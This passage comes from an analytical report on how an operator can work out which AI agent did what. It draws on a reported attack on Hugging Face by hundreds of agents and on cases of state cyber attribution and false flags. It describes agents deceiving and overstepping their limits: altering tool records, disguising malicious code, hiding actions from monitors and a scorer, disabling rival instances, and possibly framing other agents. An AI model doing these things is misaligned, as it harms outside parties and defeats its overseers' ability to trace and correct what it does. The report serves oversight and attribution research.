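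About 7% of the transcripts contained altered tool records. The researchers found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, so agents could have altered the board before it was copied. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They still think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board.

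Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the researchers also had to trust an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but doubt that they would have noticed if it had.

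These problems make the researchers' conclusions about motives less trustworthy than their conclusions about who wrote each message. A human can check whether an agent wrote a message by comparing the message with the command in the transcript. Checking why hundreds of agents joined the attack is much harder, and the researchers had no time to inspect the classification of motives carefully.

### The agents' own identity problem

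The agents also needed to know who had written a message, because they gave each other orders through the board. But they chose their own names, and any agent could post under another's. Many included their task number in their names, so agents with the same task could have nearly identical names, such as 23619B and 23619E.

On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. The impersonation wasn't framing because it was accidental, but without the admission, a reader of the board would have blamed the wrong agent. Another agent saw a risk that somebody might do the same on purpose, reasoning, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

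An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the remaining activity, responded by introducing digital signatures. It posted a public key under its name and a signed message saying that future orders to go ahead would need a signature. At least 19 agents posted public keys within about two and a half hours, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them signed with CDA23's key.

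A valid signature showed that a message came from somebody with the same secret key as before. If CDA23 had given sensible orders all morning, the agents could tell whether a new order came from the same source, and another agent could no longer impersonate CDA23 just by typing its name.

But the signatures could not show who that source was. Nobody had confirmed who owned the keys when they first appeared. If an impostor had posted a key under CDA23's name first, the impostor's orders would have passed the check and the real CDA23's would have failed. Preventing this requires a root of trust, a party that everyone already trusts to confirm who owns each key. Any agent with a copy of CDA23's secret key could also have signed as CDA23.

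The researchers also could trace messages only to a key, not to a specific agent instance. They could confirm that 90 messages carried valid signatures from CDA23's key, but they never found the agent that had set up the scheme. It was missing from the first set of transcripts, and they did not have time to search the larger set. Finding the secret key in one agent's transcript would have been strong evidence linking all 90 messages to that agent.

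Signatures also help only if the recipient checks them. At least one agent verified the first signed message and two later ones before acting on them. Another considered verifying a message that appeared to come from an agent called FRESHX, but then ran the script the message was meant to authorise, apparently without checking the signature. It reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. A random string in the right format could have fooled this agent, and the signature might even have made it less careful than it would have been with an unsigned message.

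### What other investigators would lack

The investigators had an unusual advantage because a single operator, OpenAI, owned both models and held the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. If the 700 attackers had belonged to ten companies and only one had cooperated, the investigators would have been in much the same position as the researchers with their first 285 transcripts, when they could name the author of only three messages in 15.

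OpenAI also contacted Hugging Face, without knowing that it was reporting its own agents. A criminal running the same agents would not have done this, and Hugging Face would have had only a hostname and a third-party account as evidence, both of which an attacker could have used to frame someone else. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to investigate and gave them more data when they found the first set incomplete. Nothing the researchers wrote suggests that they could have forced OpenAI to cooperate.

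Attribution was also easier because the agents made little effort to mislead human investigators. They signed their messages with fairly consistent names and reasoned openly about what they were doing. When they considered hiding something, they mostly wanted to hide it from automated checks, including a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Agents trying to frame each other would have left a much less reliable record.

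However, almost all the evidence about which of the 700 agents did what comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. OpenAI selected the data, could redact the researchers' report and did not give them direct access to its systems. The researchers saw no sign that it had removed anything from the transcripts, but they mostly had to trust OpenAI on this. Hugging Face's records independently confirm that the attack happened and roughly how.

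## How do states decide who carried out a cyber attack?

States attribute cyber attacks by combining technical traces with other intelligence, comparing possible culprits, and judging how well the evidence supports the best explanation. They rarely get the attacker's own logs, as investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, so they rely heavily on hackers' habit of reusing tools, servers and routines. Such habits are a poor way to tell apart two instances of the same AI model. But an operator, unlike a state investigating its enemies, can record what its agents do.

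### Three levels of investigation

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution with their Q model, which divides an investigation into three levels.

| Level | What investigators want to know | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | How the attack worked | How did the intruder get in? Which code and servers did they use? |
| Operational | What kind of attack and attacker it was | How much preparation did it take? Was it part of a larger campaign? Did an insider help? |
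| Strategic | Who is responsible, and why | What damage did they intend? What did they stand to gain? |

Investigators move back and forth between the levels, but they are usually less certain at the higher ones. For example, they can learn from log files how an intruder got in, but they can rarely determine a motive from code.

Investigators therefore need other sources to answer the higher-level questions. In 1998 US investigators discovered that foreign spies were stealing data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a campaign now known as Moonlight Maze. They added intercepted communications and human sources to the technical evidence. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

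Investigators sometimes link technical evidence to an organisation by identifying an individual. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the username "cpyy", which had appeared in a series of breaches, to a man with an online photo album. Details in a folder called "office" led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because it combines several sources, but they report that leading security companies disagree about the value of researching individuals.

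Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time available and the attacker's sophistication. Governments also put more effort into it when the damage is greater, so an attack may have no named culprit because nobody thought it worth investigating.

They also claim that attackers reliably make mistakes. This is harder to establish, because their examples mostly come from published investigations that succeeded, and an attacker who made no mistakes would probably not appear in those.

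### What the clues are worth

In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) draws on the guide to describe five kinds of evidence:

- **Tradecraft** is the attacker's methods and habits. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes that attackers find it harder to change these wholesale than to change their tools.
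- **Malware** can identify an attacker if few people have the code. Many groups use the same common tools, which identify nobody.
- **Infrastructure** includes the servers and domain names behind the attack. Attackers often reuse them to save money, but can also hijack somebody else's.
- **Intent** is the reason for choosing a particular victim. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, warns that motive is hard to infer from the choice of target alone.
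- **Outside reporting** comes from security companies, think tanks and the news media.

Investigators use an attacker's working hours and language as supporting evidence, though Rid and Buchanan regard both as easy to fake. In 2014 the US indicted five Chinese officers. Prosecutors said the officers had set their servers to stop checking for instructions at night, at weekends and during lunch, a schedule that matched office hours in Shanghai. Careto, malware that the Russian company Kaspersky discovered, contained Spanish slang, and its makers had used computers with Spanish language settings. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted false technical clues that pointed to other attackers.

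The likelihood ratio of a clue depends on how well the clue fits the suspect and how easily somebody else could have produced it. Spanish slang fits a Spanish speaker well, but anyone with a slang dictionary could have typed it.

Investigators can also link a new attack to an earlier one whose culprit they have identified. ICRC's *Know your enemy, know yourself* (2019) points out that this fails if the attacker is new, or has started again with different tools and methods. The link also can't be more reliable than the original attribution. If investigators blamed the wrong group for the first attack, they may blame it for later ones too.

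### Testing rival explanations

Evidence that fits one suspect may fit others equally well, so analysts use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. *From Chatter to Chain of Custody*, a guide by the security company Qintel, recommends considering at least three explanations: a known group carried out the attack, a copycat imitated that group, or the attack was a false flag (an operation designed to look like someone else's work). The analyst then scores how well the evidence fits each explanation and eliminates the weakest.

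The spying program Duqu shared key parts with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The shared parts alone fit a copycat fairly well, since anyone with an infected computer had a copy of Stuxnet. But the security company Symantec, which Rid and Buchanan quote, found that Duqu's makers had access to Stuxnet's source code. Victims had only the compiled program, which computers can run but people find much harder to reuse.

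The source code is strong evidence against an ordinary copycat, but weaker evidence against someone who had stolen the code or against a second group with the same supplier. Rid and Buchanan mention that some suppliers provide the same software to several hacking groups. The method can only eliminate explanations that the analyst has thought of, so it matters whether the analyst has considered these two.

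Analysts may also favour the explanation they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that the group behind a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco consisted of local Shia activists. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed the group, even without evidence of a link. To guard against such errors, investigators check their hypotheses against several sources and consider competing theories, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a separate team repeat the whole investigation in serious cases.

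Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a system that scores the strength of each piece of evidence and then tests the conclusion against alternatives, but Rid and Buchanan think that no technical routine can calculate or fully automate attribution. Analysts who score evidence have to make their assumptions explicit, but a precise score can hide a guess about how likely it is that somebody planted the evidence.

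### What "high confidence" means

US investigators usually attach one of three confidence levels to an attribution. The Congressional Research Service defines them as follows:

| Confidence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Investigators believe the attribution beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative |
| Moderate | The evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible |
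| Low | The evidence points to one actor, but there are significant gaps |

The security company Sophos adapts the American scale for its own reports. In its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence also means that researchers have found little potential for deception. By that standard, an operator who has not considered whether another agent planted the evidence can't have high confidence, however much evidence there is.

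US intelligence analysts also distinguish confidence from probability. Garzoni (2024), a former FBI cyber official, writes in the first part of *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* that analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. If reliable records show that exactly three agents could have deleted a file, and nothing else distinguishes them, the operator can be highly confident in the evidence while giving each agent only a one in three chance of having deleted it.

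The three levels in the table blur this distinction, because "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how probable the conclusion is. The phrase comes from criminal trials, but intelligence assessments don't follow courts' rules of evidence, and Garzoni says it is hard to turn an intelligence judgement into a case for court. An official's high confidence therefore doesn't show that a jury would convict.

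### Why people doubt official attributions

Governments often ask the public to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. In October 2016, US agencies said they were confident that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (Banks, 2017) notes that their statement gave no evidence.

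Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, examined 164 official attributions: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and six by Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, although this became slightly more common over time. Only a few stated how confident or likely the conclusion was, so readers often can't tell whether a conclusion is nearly certain or just plausible.

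Governments have a good reason to keep evidence secret, because publishing it can reveal how they got it. But they can publish more than a bare accusation. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers described the victims, the stolen data and the timing of the thefts, but it contained less technical detail than a report on the same military unit the security company Mandiant had published 15 months earlier. Rid and Buchanan think that publishing more evidence also improves attribution, because other experts can find mistakes and add their own evidence. Several companies and research institutes used this process to work out how Stuxnet operated.

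*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another to publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation. A state could still choose to stay silent. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands oppose such a rule and regard public attribution as a political decision. An accusation can also lead to large losses for other parties. After the US and its allies attributed the NotPetya attack to the Russian military, insurers used war exclusions to reject claims from companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

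Official attributions also vary in how precisely they name the culprit. The Congressional Research Service's list, updated in January 2025, contains 44 campaigns that the US government has attributed to people working for other states. One is Salt Typhoon, in which hackers broke into telecommunications companies to steal customers' communications. The list names China but no organisation within it, whereas the 2014 indictment named five officers.

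Identifying the hacker may not settle whether a state is legally responsible for an attack. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, addresses that question of responsibility. A state is generally responsible for the actions of its own soldiers and officials, and of people acting on its instructions, but not for those of every hacker who lives there. Similarly, an operator of AI agents can identify which agent acted and still not know which principal it acted for.

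### Would an independent investigator help?

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposes an international organisation that would investigate major cyber attacks and publish its evidence, but would not punish anyone. Companies and other non-state groups could join, but states could not be formal members. Davis and colleagues work at RAND, a US research organisation, and Microsoft paid for the study.

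Rupp and Paulus mainly argue that people distrust governments that accuse their rivals based on secret evidence. The rivals make accusations too. Rupp and Paulus mention that in June 2023 Russia's security service accused the US National Security Agency of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats. An outsider who can't see either side's evidence has little reason beyond prior trust to believe one government over the other.

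Davis and colleagues admit that the organisation they propose would sometimes fail because it would lack government intelligence. Rid and Buchanan consider this a serious disadvantage, since they think only states can attribute the most sophisticated attacks with high certainty. In their view, intelligence beyond the technical traces matters most at the strategic level, so an independent body would probably be weakest at showing which government was responsible.

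Eichensehr thinks such a body should supplement the current mix of governments, companies and researchers rather than replace it. This seems right, because separate investigators can check each other's conclusions, at least if they don't all rely on the same evidence.

The outside researchers who studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI for most of their evidence. An independent body investigating AI incidents would need the right to see operators' records. Without it, the body would often have only what the victim could see.

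### Which clues carry over to AI agents

If agents A, B and C in the deleted price table example all ran the same model, **tradecraft** would be nearly useless for telling them apart. A hacking group develops its habits over years, whereas every instance of a model starts with the same ones. A deletion in B's usual style would probably match A's and C's styles too.

Habits can still identify the model. Suppose ten agents could have deleted the file, and each is equally likely to have done it. Eight run one model and two run another. The commit message is in a style that the first model uses 90% of the time and the second uses 10% of the time. The probability that the culprit runs the first model is now about 97% (7.2/7.4). But the probability that any particular agent running that model is the culprit has only risen from 10% to about 12%.

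Instances can develop some habits of their own because they have different instructions, tools and memories. B writes tests, so it might run the test suite before every commit. But A and C can see B's commits in the shared history and copy B's style. A language model can imitate another instance's commit messages with almost no effort, whereas a human team has to do considerable work to imitate another hacking group.

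**Malware** can also be unreliable evidence of which agent acted. Agents can write new code for each task, and instances of one model may write very similar code. Agents can also run each other's scripts, so finding agent B's script on a compromised system doesn't show that B ran it.

An agent's knowledge is often better evidence. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed information about Iran's centrifuges, which ruled out most suspects. Suppose that whoever deleted `rates.csv` also deleted a hidden backup, and the transcripts show that only C had come across its location. This is strong evidence that C was involved, though C could have told B where to find the backup. States usually have to guess what their suspects knew, but an operator with complete transcripts can check this for every agent.

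**Infrastructure** can be much better evidence against an agent than against a state's hackers. An operator can give each instance its own container and network address, and record which instance sent each command. But this only helps if agents can't use each other's containers. In the July attack, agents used a hijacked sandbox belonging to another company's customer, so anyone relying on its address would have blamed the wrong party.

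Agents can run at any hour, so the time of day does little to identify them. Exact running times are more useful because they can rule agents out. If no run of B was active when somebody pushed the commit, B probably didn't push it, but the operator would still need to check whether B had left a script running, as agents did on Anthropic's shared server.

**Intent** is easier to find in one way, because the operator can read each agent's task. But the task may explain the behaviour without identifying the agent. The three instances on Anthropic's server had almost the same task, so all of them had a reason to disable their rivals. In the price table example, no agent's task included deleting the file. The motive could have come from a note, a web page or another agent's message, so the operator also needs to know what each instance read.

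Outside reporting still helps if the source has its own records. The code host can confirm which account pushed a commit, and the model vendor may know which requests came before the commit. Reports from the other agents are less useful because those agents may be guilty, mistaken or repeating each other.

An operator investigating its own agents therefore starts from a very different position:

| | State investigating a foreign attack | Operator investigating its own agents |
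|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Any number of groups, some unknown | A known list of agents, plus any outsider who got in |
| Tools and servers | The attacker chooses them | The operator can choose them |
| Records | Traces the attacker left, plus intelligence | Whatever the operator chose to record |
| Experiments | Cannot rerun the attacker's decision | Can rerun an agent, though it may behave differently |
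| Time | Sometimes years | Sometimes minutes, if an agent is still causing damage |
| Audience | Allies, rivals, the public and courts | Often only the operator, unless outsiders were harmed |

Most of the operator's advantages depend on decisions it made before the incident. If three agents share an account and nobody kept their transcripts, the operator has a short list of suspects but little evidence of which one was responsible. It may even be worse off than a state, because hacking groups at least differ in their habits.

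The same dispute over credibility arises when an agent harms someone outside the organisation, because the operator holds most of the evidence and may have to pay for the damage. The victim therefore has good reason to doubt a report that blames an intruder or another company's agent. The operator could reasonably be held to Eichensehr's standard for states, which is to release enough evidence for someone else to check the accusation.

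## What do false-flag operations show about planted evidence?

False-flag operations show that even fairly crude planted evidence can mislead capable investigators, and that an authentic clue can still point to the wrong culprit. A useful rule is that a clue's value is roughly proportional to the difficulty the real culprit would have in faking it, although "difficulty" needs careful definition.

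Investigators can only study false flags that were exposed. A perfect one would be recorded as another group's attack, so investigators can't tell from the known cases how often planted evidence succeeds.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. It also disabled ski lifts at a nearby resort, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*.

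The attackers planted several clues that pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The most convincing was a Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to list the tools that built it. A Rich header can help identify the computer on which a program was built. Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroys files, had the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus program. Kaspersky's automated matching system found that header in no other file, harmless or malicious.

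Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, found two weaker links to Lazarus. The malware looked for a file called `evtchk.txt`, and Lazarus had used the name `evtchk.bat` when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. The malware's wiper, like Lazarus's, also overwrote only the beginning of large files. But another company had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

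Other clues pointed to China. The security company Intezer found that 18.5% of the malware's code matched a tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a free program for stealing passwords. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in another Chinese group's malware.

These clues misled some experts for a few days. On 12 February, Intezer reported links between the malware and China. Microsoft reported that the malware contained a known exploit, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Recorded Future, another security company, noticed the similarities to Lazarus but declined to name a culprit.

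Establishing who was responsible took much longer. Within weeks, the Washington Post cited two unnamed US officials who blamed Russian military spies, but in March Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020, 32 months after the attack. A false flag can therefore help its makers even if it convinces no one of a particular story. Talos warned that a guilty state could cite researchers' mistaken attributions when denying an accusation.

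The forged header was detectable because it didn't match the rest of the program. Kaspersky explains that the header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming software from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky used the 2010 version to build an almost identical program and got a completely different header. Somebody must have copied the forged header from the Lazarus program.

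The automated system had reported a perfect match, but Kaspersky's researchers checked it by hand because other evidence did not fit. North Korea had little motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. The malware also protected one of its components with the password "123", whereas Lazarus used passwords of at least 30 characters.

The attackers also left a genuine header on another copy of the wiper, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. According to its timestamp, the attackers built this copy at 10:42 GMT, almost two hours after the attack on the resort began. It lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

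Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real culprit. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blames a GRU unit known as Sandworm, which it says posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. It gives both a confidence level and a probability, stating with high confidence that the unit "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the attack.

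On the same day, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six GRU officers and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020). The indictment alleges that the attackers spent time in the preceding months studying Lazarus malware so that they could imitate it. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one gives some idea of how much work the forgery took.

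### TV5Monde

In April 2015, hackers who claimed to represent the Islamic State group took the French television network TV5Monde off the air. SecurityWeek reported that they also posted jihadist propaganda on its website and its Facebook and Twitter accounts. They called themselves the "CyberCaliphate", according to Hackread's *From TV5Monde to Govt*, and the planted evidence was little more than this name and some slogans.

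The claim misdirected suspicion for about two months. By 9 June, a judicial source had told reporters that investigators were focusing on Russian hackers known as APT28, according to *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015). The French government did not make an accusation until April 2025, when the Foreign Ministry announced in *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) that the GRU had used APT28 to sabotage TV5Monde.

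Outsiders must take much of this attribution on trust. The reports from June 2015 relied on an unnamed source. *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services, private companies, and media* (Global Voices, 2025) says the 2025 accusation was the first France had made against Russia based on its own intelligence. The case is therefore better evidence of how little a false flag may need than of how to detect one.

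### Turla's Iranian tools

Turla is a hacking group that the US and French governments attribute to the FSB, Russia's security service. In 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), working with the US National Security Agency, reported that Turla had been using Iranian hackers' tools and servers. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) explains that Turla broke into the Iranian hackers' systems and stole lists of their victims, passwords for their servers, and the code needed to build copies of their tools. Turla also used their control servers to send its own malware to victims.

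Turla used the genuine Iranian spying programs Neuron and Nautilus, operated them with Iranian keys, and sometimes attacked from Iranian servers. Kaspersky could expose the Rich header by showing that it was fake, but a victim of Turla could have confirmed that all of this evidence was authentic and still wrongly blamed Iran.

The NCSC said the attacks would appear Iranian to their victims. But *Hacking the Hackers*, in The Moscow Times, reports that British officials knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran as a result.

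Turla could also have been blamed for Iranian attacks. NCSC's *Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware* (November 2017) described Neuron and Nautilus as part of Turla's campaign. The agency did not report their Iranian origin until October 2019. For almost two years, an organisation that found Neuron on its server had good reason to suspect Turla, even if Iranian hackers had installed it.

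Investigators worked out what had happened by comparing many victims. On some computers, the spying program had been installed from an internet address linked to Iran and later connected to from an address linked to Turla. They also recovered a log of Turla scanning more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian backdoor (a hidden way into a system), with possible finds marked "MAY BE SHELL". Whoever installed the backdoors would have known where they were, so the log is good evidence that Turla was neither the Iranian group nor working closely with it.

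Symantec's *Waterbug*, whose title is another name for Turla, describes one victim in the Middle East. On 12 January 2018, a computer on the victim's network downloaded a password-stealing tool from a server belonging to the Iranian group. But the tool's makers had packed its code using a method that Symantec had seen only in Turla's malware, and one of Turla's programs had appeared on the same computer the day before. Turla also attacked other computers on the network from its own servers, which suggests that framing Iran was not its main aim.

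Symantec considered four explanations, including a deliberate false flag and a convenient way into the network, but could not determine which was right. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, described Turla's operation as opportunistic rather than an attempt to frame anyone, according to Silicon UK's *Russian Cyber-Spies ‘Hijacked Iranian Attack Infrastructure’*. But he also said Turla wanted to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them".

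These statements are compatible if Turla mainly wanted access and regarded the disguise as a bonus. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla has used the tools and servers of at least six other groups in seven years, and assesses that it did so purely to help with spying. Turla therefore impersonated other groups, but did not necessarily intend to frame them. A victim who blamed Iran would have been wrong whether or not Turla intended it.

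### What a clue would cost to fake

The rule that a clue should count for more the harder it is to fake works well for the TV5Monde attack. Anyone who could post on the network's accounts could claim to be from Islamic State, so the claim was almost useless as evidence of who the attackers were. The rule also explains why Talos put little weight on the file name in Olympic Destroyer, which anyone could have copied from a published report.

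The rule that evidence is stronger when it is harder to fake seems to fail for Turla. Breaking into another country's spying operation is very hard for almost anyone, so under this rule an Iranian server appears to be excellent evidence of an Iranian attacker. But Turla wanted the Iranian group's stolen data and access anyway, and once it had broken in, using the group's servers as a disguise took little extra effort. Symantec also notes that the Iranian control panel was known to be vulnerable, so taking it over may have been fairly easy.

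The strength of planted-looking evidence therefore depends on how much extra work the particular suspect would need to forge it, given the access it already has. Suppose the operator in the deleted price table example finds a log entry showing that B deleted `rates.csv`. Forging the entry might require A to break into the log server. If C maintains that server, C could forge the same entry with one command. The entry is then decent evidence that A did not frame B, but it does little to rule out C.

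Forgers also weigh the effort against what they hope to gain. Months of studying Lazarus may be worthwhile to avoid blame for an attack on the Olympics, but not for vandalising a small company's website. Even a clue that nobody could forge is weak evidence if innocent agents often leave it by accident.

A single clue can be much easier to fake than a consistent set of clues. Copying a Rich header takes little work once somebody knows where to find it. To make the rest of the wiper match, the forgers would have had to build it with the same old tools and check that it contained nothing newer. Investigators should therefore test a suspicious clue against details that a forger might not have thought to change.

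However, publishing such a test shows the next forger what to fix. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers may have wanted to see how researchers responded so they could make better false flags. Operators face the same trade-off if agents can read their reports on past incidents.

AI should make imitation easier by doing much of the work involved, such as studying another group's programs, as the alleged forgers of Olympic Destroyer did. Agents can already copy each other's commit messages with almost no effort. It is less certain how much easier AI makes it to imitate an experienced hacking group convincingly, since the imitator must also match the group's choice of targets, its servers and its behaviour over months.

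Stylistic clues will probably lose value faster than clues that depend on access, such as a signature made with a key no other agent can reach.

### How the chance of planting changes the odds

Suppose one of five agents deleted `rates.csv`, and each is equally likely to have done it. The operator finds a marker pointing to agent A, such as a comment in A's unusual format. The probability of A leaving this marker is 0.9 if A deleted the file, and the probability of it appearing by accident is 0.01 if another agent did. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90.

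Imagine 1,000 cases like this:

- A is guilty in 200 cases, and the marker appears in 180 of them.
- Another agent is guilty in 800 cases, and the marker appears in 8 of them.

A is therefore guilty in 180 of the 188 cases with a marker, or about 96%.

Now suppose that if A is innocent, the real culprit plants the marker with probability 0.3. Among the 800 cases in which A is innocent, 240 contain a planted marker and about 6 contain an accidental one. A is guilty in 180 of the roughly 426 cases with a marker, or about 42%. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 2.9.

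A is still the most likely culprit, because each of the other four agents has only about a 14% chance of being guilty. But A is now more likely to be innocent than guilty. The result depends heavily on the chance of planting:

| Probability that a different culprit would plant the marker | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 79% |
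| 0.1 | 8.3 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% |

In the last row, the marker is just as likely to appear whether or not A is guilty, so it tells the operator nothing.

A more distinctive marker doesn't solve this problem. If the chance of an accidental match fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the likelihood ratio in the 0.3 row would only rise from 2.9 to 3. The forged Rich header looked like excellent evidence because it matched no known file outside Lazarus. That made an accidental match extremely unlikely, but it had no bearing on whether somebody had copied the header.

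The 0.3 figure is the chance that another culprit would frame A in particular. That is high, and would make sense if A already had a bad reputation or left markers that were especially easy to copy. If a culprit instead frames somebody 30% of the time and picks one of the other four agents at random, the chance that it frames A is only 0.075, and the probability that A is guilty is about 73%.

For AI agents doing ordinary work, an operator has to guess this number. Calculating the result for several values at least shows how much it depends on the guess. Here, an operator who thinks planting is very rare would be almost sure that A is guilty, while one who thinks it is common would not.

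### Why two clues may be no better than one

Suppose the operator finds another marker pointing to A, also with a 0.9 probability of appearing if A is guilty and 0.01 by accident. If nobody plants evidence and the markers are independent, the operator can multiply the two ratios of 90 to get 8,100, which raises the probability that A is guilty to 99.95%.

Multiplying the two markers' likelihood ratios is a mistake if a framer who plants one marker would also plant the other. With a 0.3 chance of planting, each marker has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, so the operator might multiply 2.9 by 2.9 and conclude that A is 68% likely to be guilty. But the chance of finding both markers is still about 0.3 when another agent is guilty, and it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, when A is guilty. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.7, and the probability that A is guilty is about 40%.

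The extra marker makes A look slightly less guilty, because a guilty agent sometimes fails to leave one of its usual markers, whereas this framer always plants both. Real framers make mistakes too, but once somebody is planting evidence, more evidence of the same kind still adds little.

In Olympic Destroyer, the file name, the wiping method and the Rich header all pointed to Lazarus. One group could have copied all three while studying the same few Lazarus programs, so they were not independent clues. Several companies noticed similarities to Lazarus, but their agreement added little evidence because they were all examining the same malware.

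A clue adds much more evidence if planting it would require separate access. Suppose the operator also has a network record showing that the delete command came from A's container. If guilty, A would leave this record 90% of the time. A framer who had planted the marker would fake the record only 2% of the time, and an accidental false match would occur 1% of the time. The record has a likelihood ratio of about 30, which raises the probability that A is guilty from 42% to about 96%.

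The evidence against Turla was stronger partly because it came from different sources. Symantec had the unusual packing method and the sequence of events on one network. The NCSC and its American partner had connection records from many other victims and a log of Turla's scans. Anyone trying to frame Turla would have had to fake all of this evidence consistently.

### When the fake may be staged too

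Forged evidence against Lazarus doesn't prove that Lazarus is innocent, because Lazarus could have forged it badly on purpose. Kaspersky considered this possibility and thought it unlikely. Lazarus had no obvious motive for the attack, and the plan would depend on researchers being skilled enough to find the fake header and then spot the mismatch, which an attacker can't easily predict.

The evidence against the next suspect, a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy, was open to the same doubt. Kaspersky found that the attackers had used two internet services that Sofacy had used before, but both accept Bitcoin, so almost anyone could have used them to imitate Sofacy. Kaspersky wondered whether somebody was framing Sofacy, or whether Sofacy was taking revenge on Lazarus, which had earlier planted Russian clues in attacks on banks. Sofacy, also called APT28, is part of the GRU. Britain eventually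 blamed a different GRU unit, so the clue had pointed to the right agency but the wrong group within it.

Any clue could be fake, an apparent fake could be a double bluff, and so on, but each extra layer of deception is usually less likely than the one before because the attacker must do more work and predict investigators more accurately.

For example, suppose the operator proves that somebody forged the marker against A. Another culprit would leave such an obvious forgery with probability 0.3, but A would forge evidence against itself with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07, so the probability that A is guilty falls from 20% to less than 2%.

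But if the operator clears every agent it finds forged evidence against, a guilty agent has a good reason to frame itself. If a guilty A would do this as often as any other culprit would frame A, the forgery is no evidence either way, and A's probability of guilt returns to 20%. The operator should therefore treat a failed frame as evidence in A's favour, but not as proof.

The best way to deal with planted evidence is to find evidence that the forger didn't control. Talos suggested that intercepted communications or human sources might provide it, but added that the organisations holding such evidence may be the least willing to share it. An operator can look for signs of preparation in its agents' traces. An agent has to learn A's comment format before copying it, so its trace may show it studying A's comments shortly before the deletion. But if every agent normally reads A's commits, this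 will do little to distinguish the framer from the others.

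## What ties an account or key to one particular agent?

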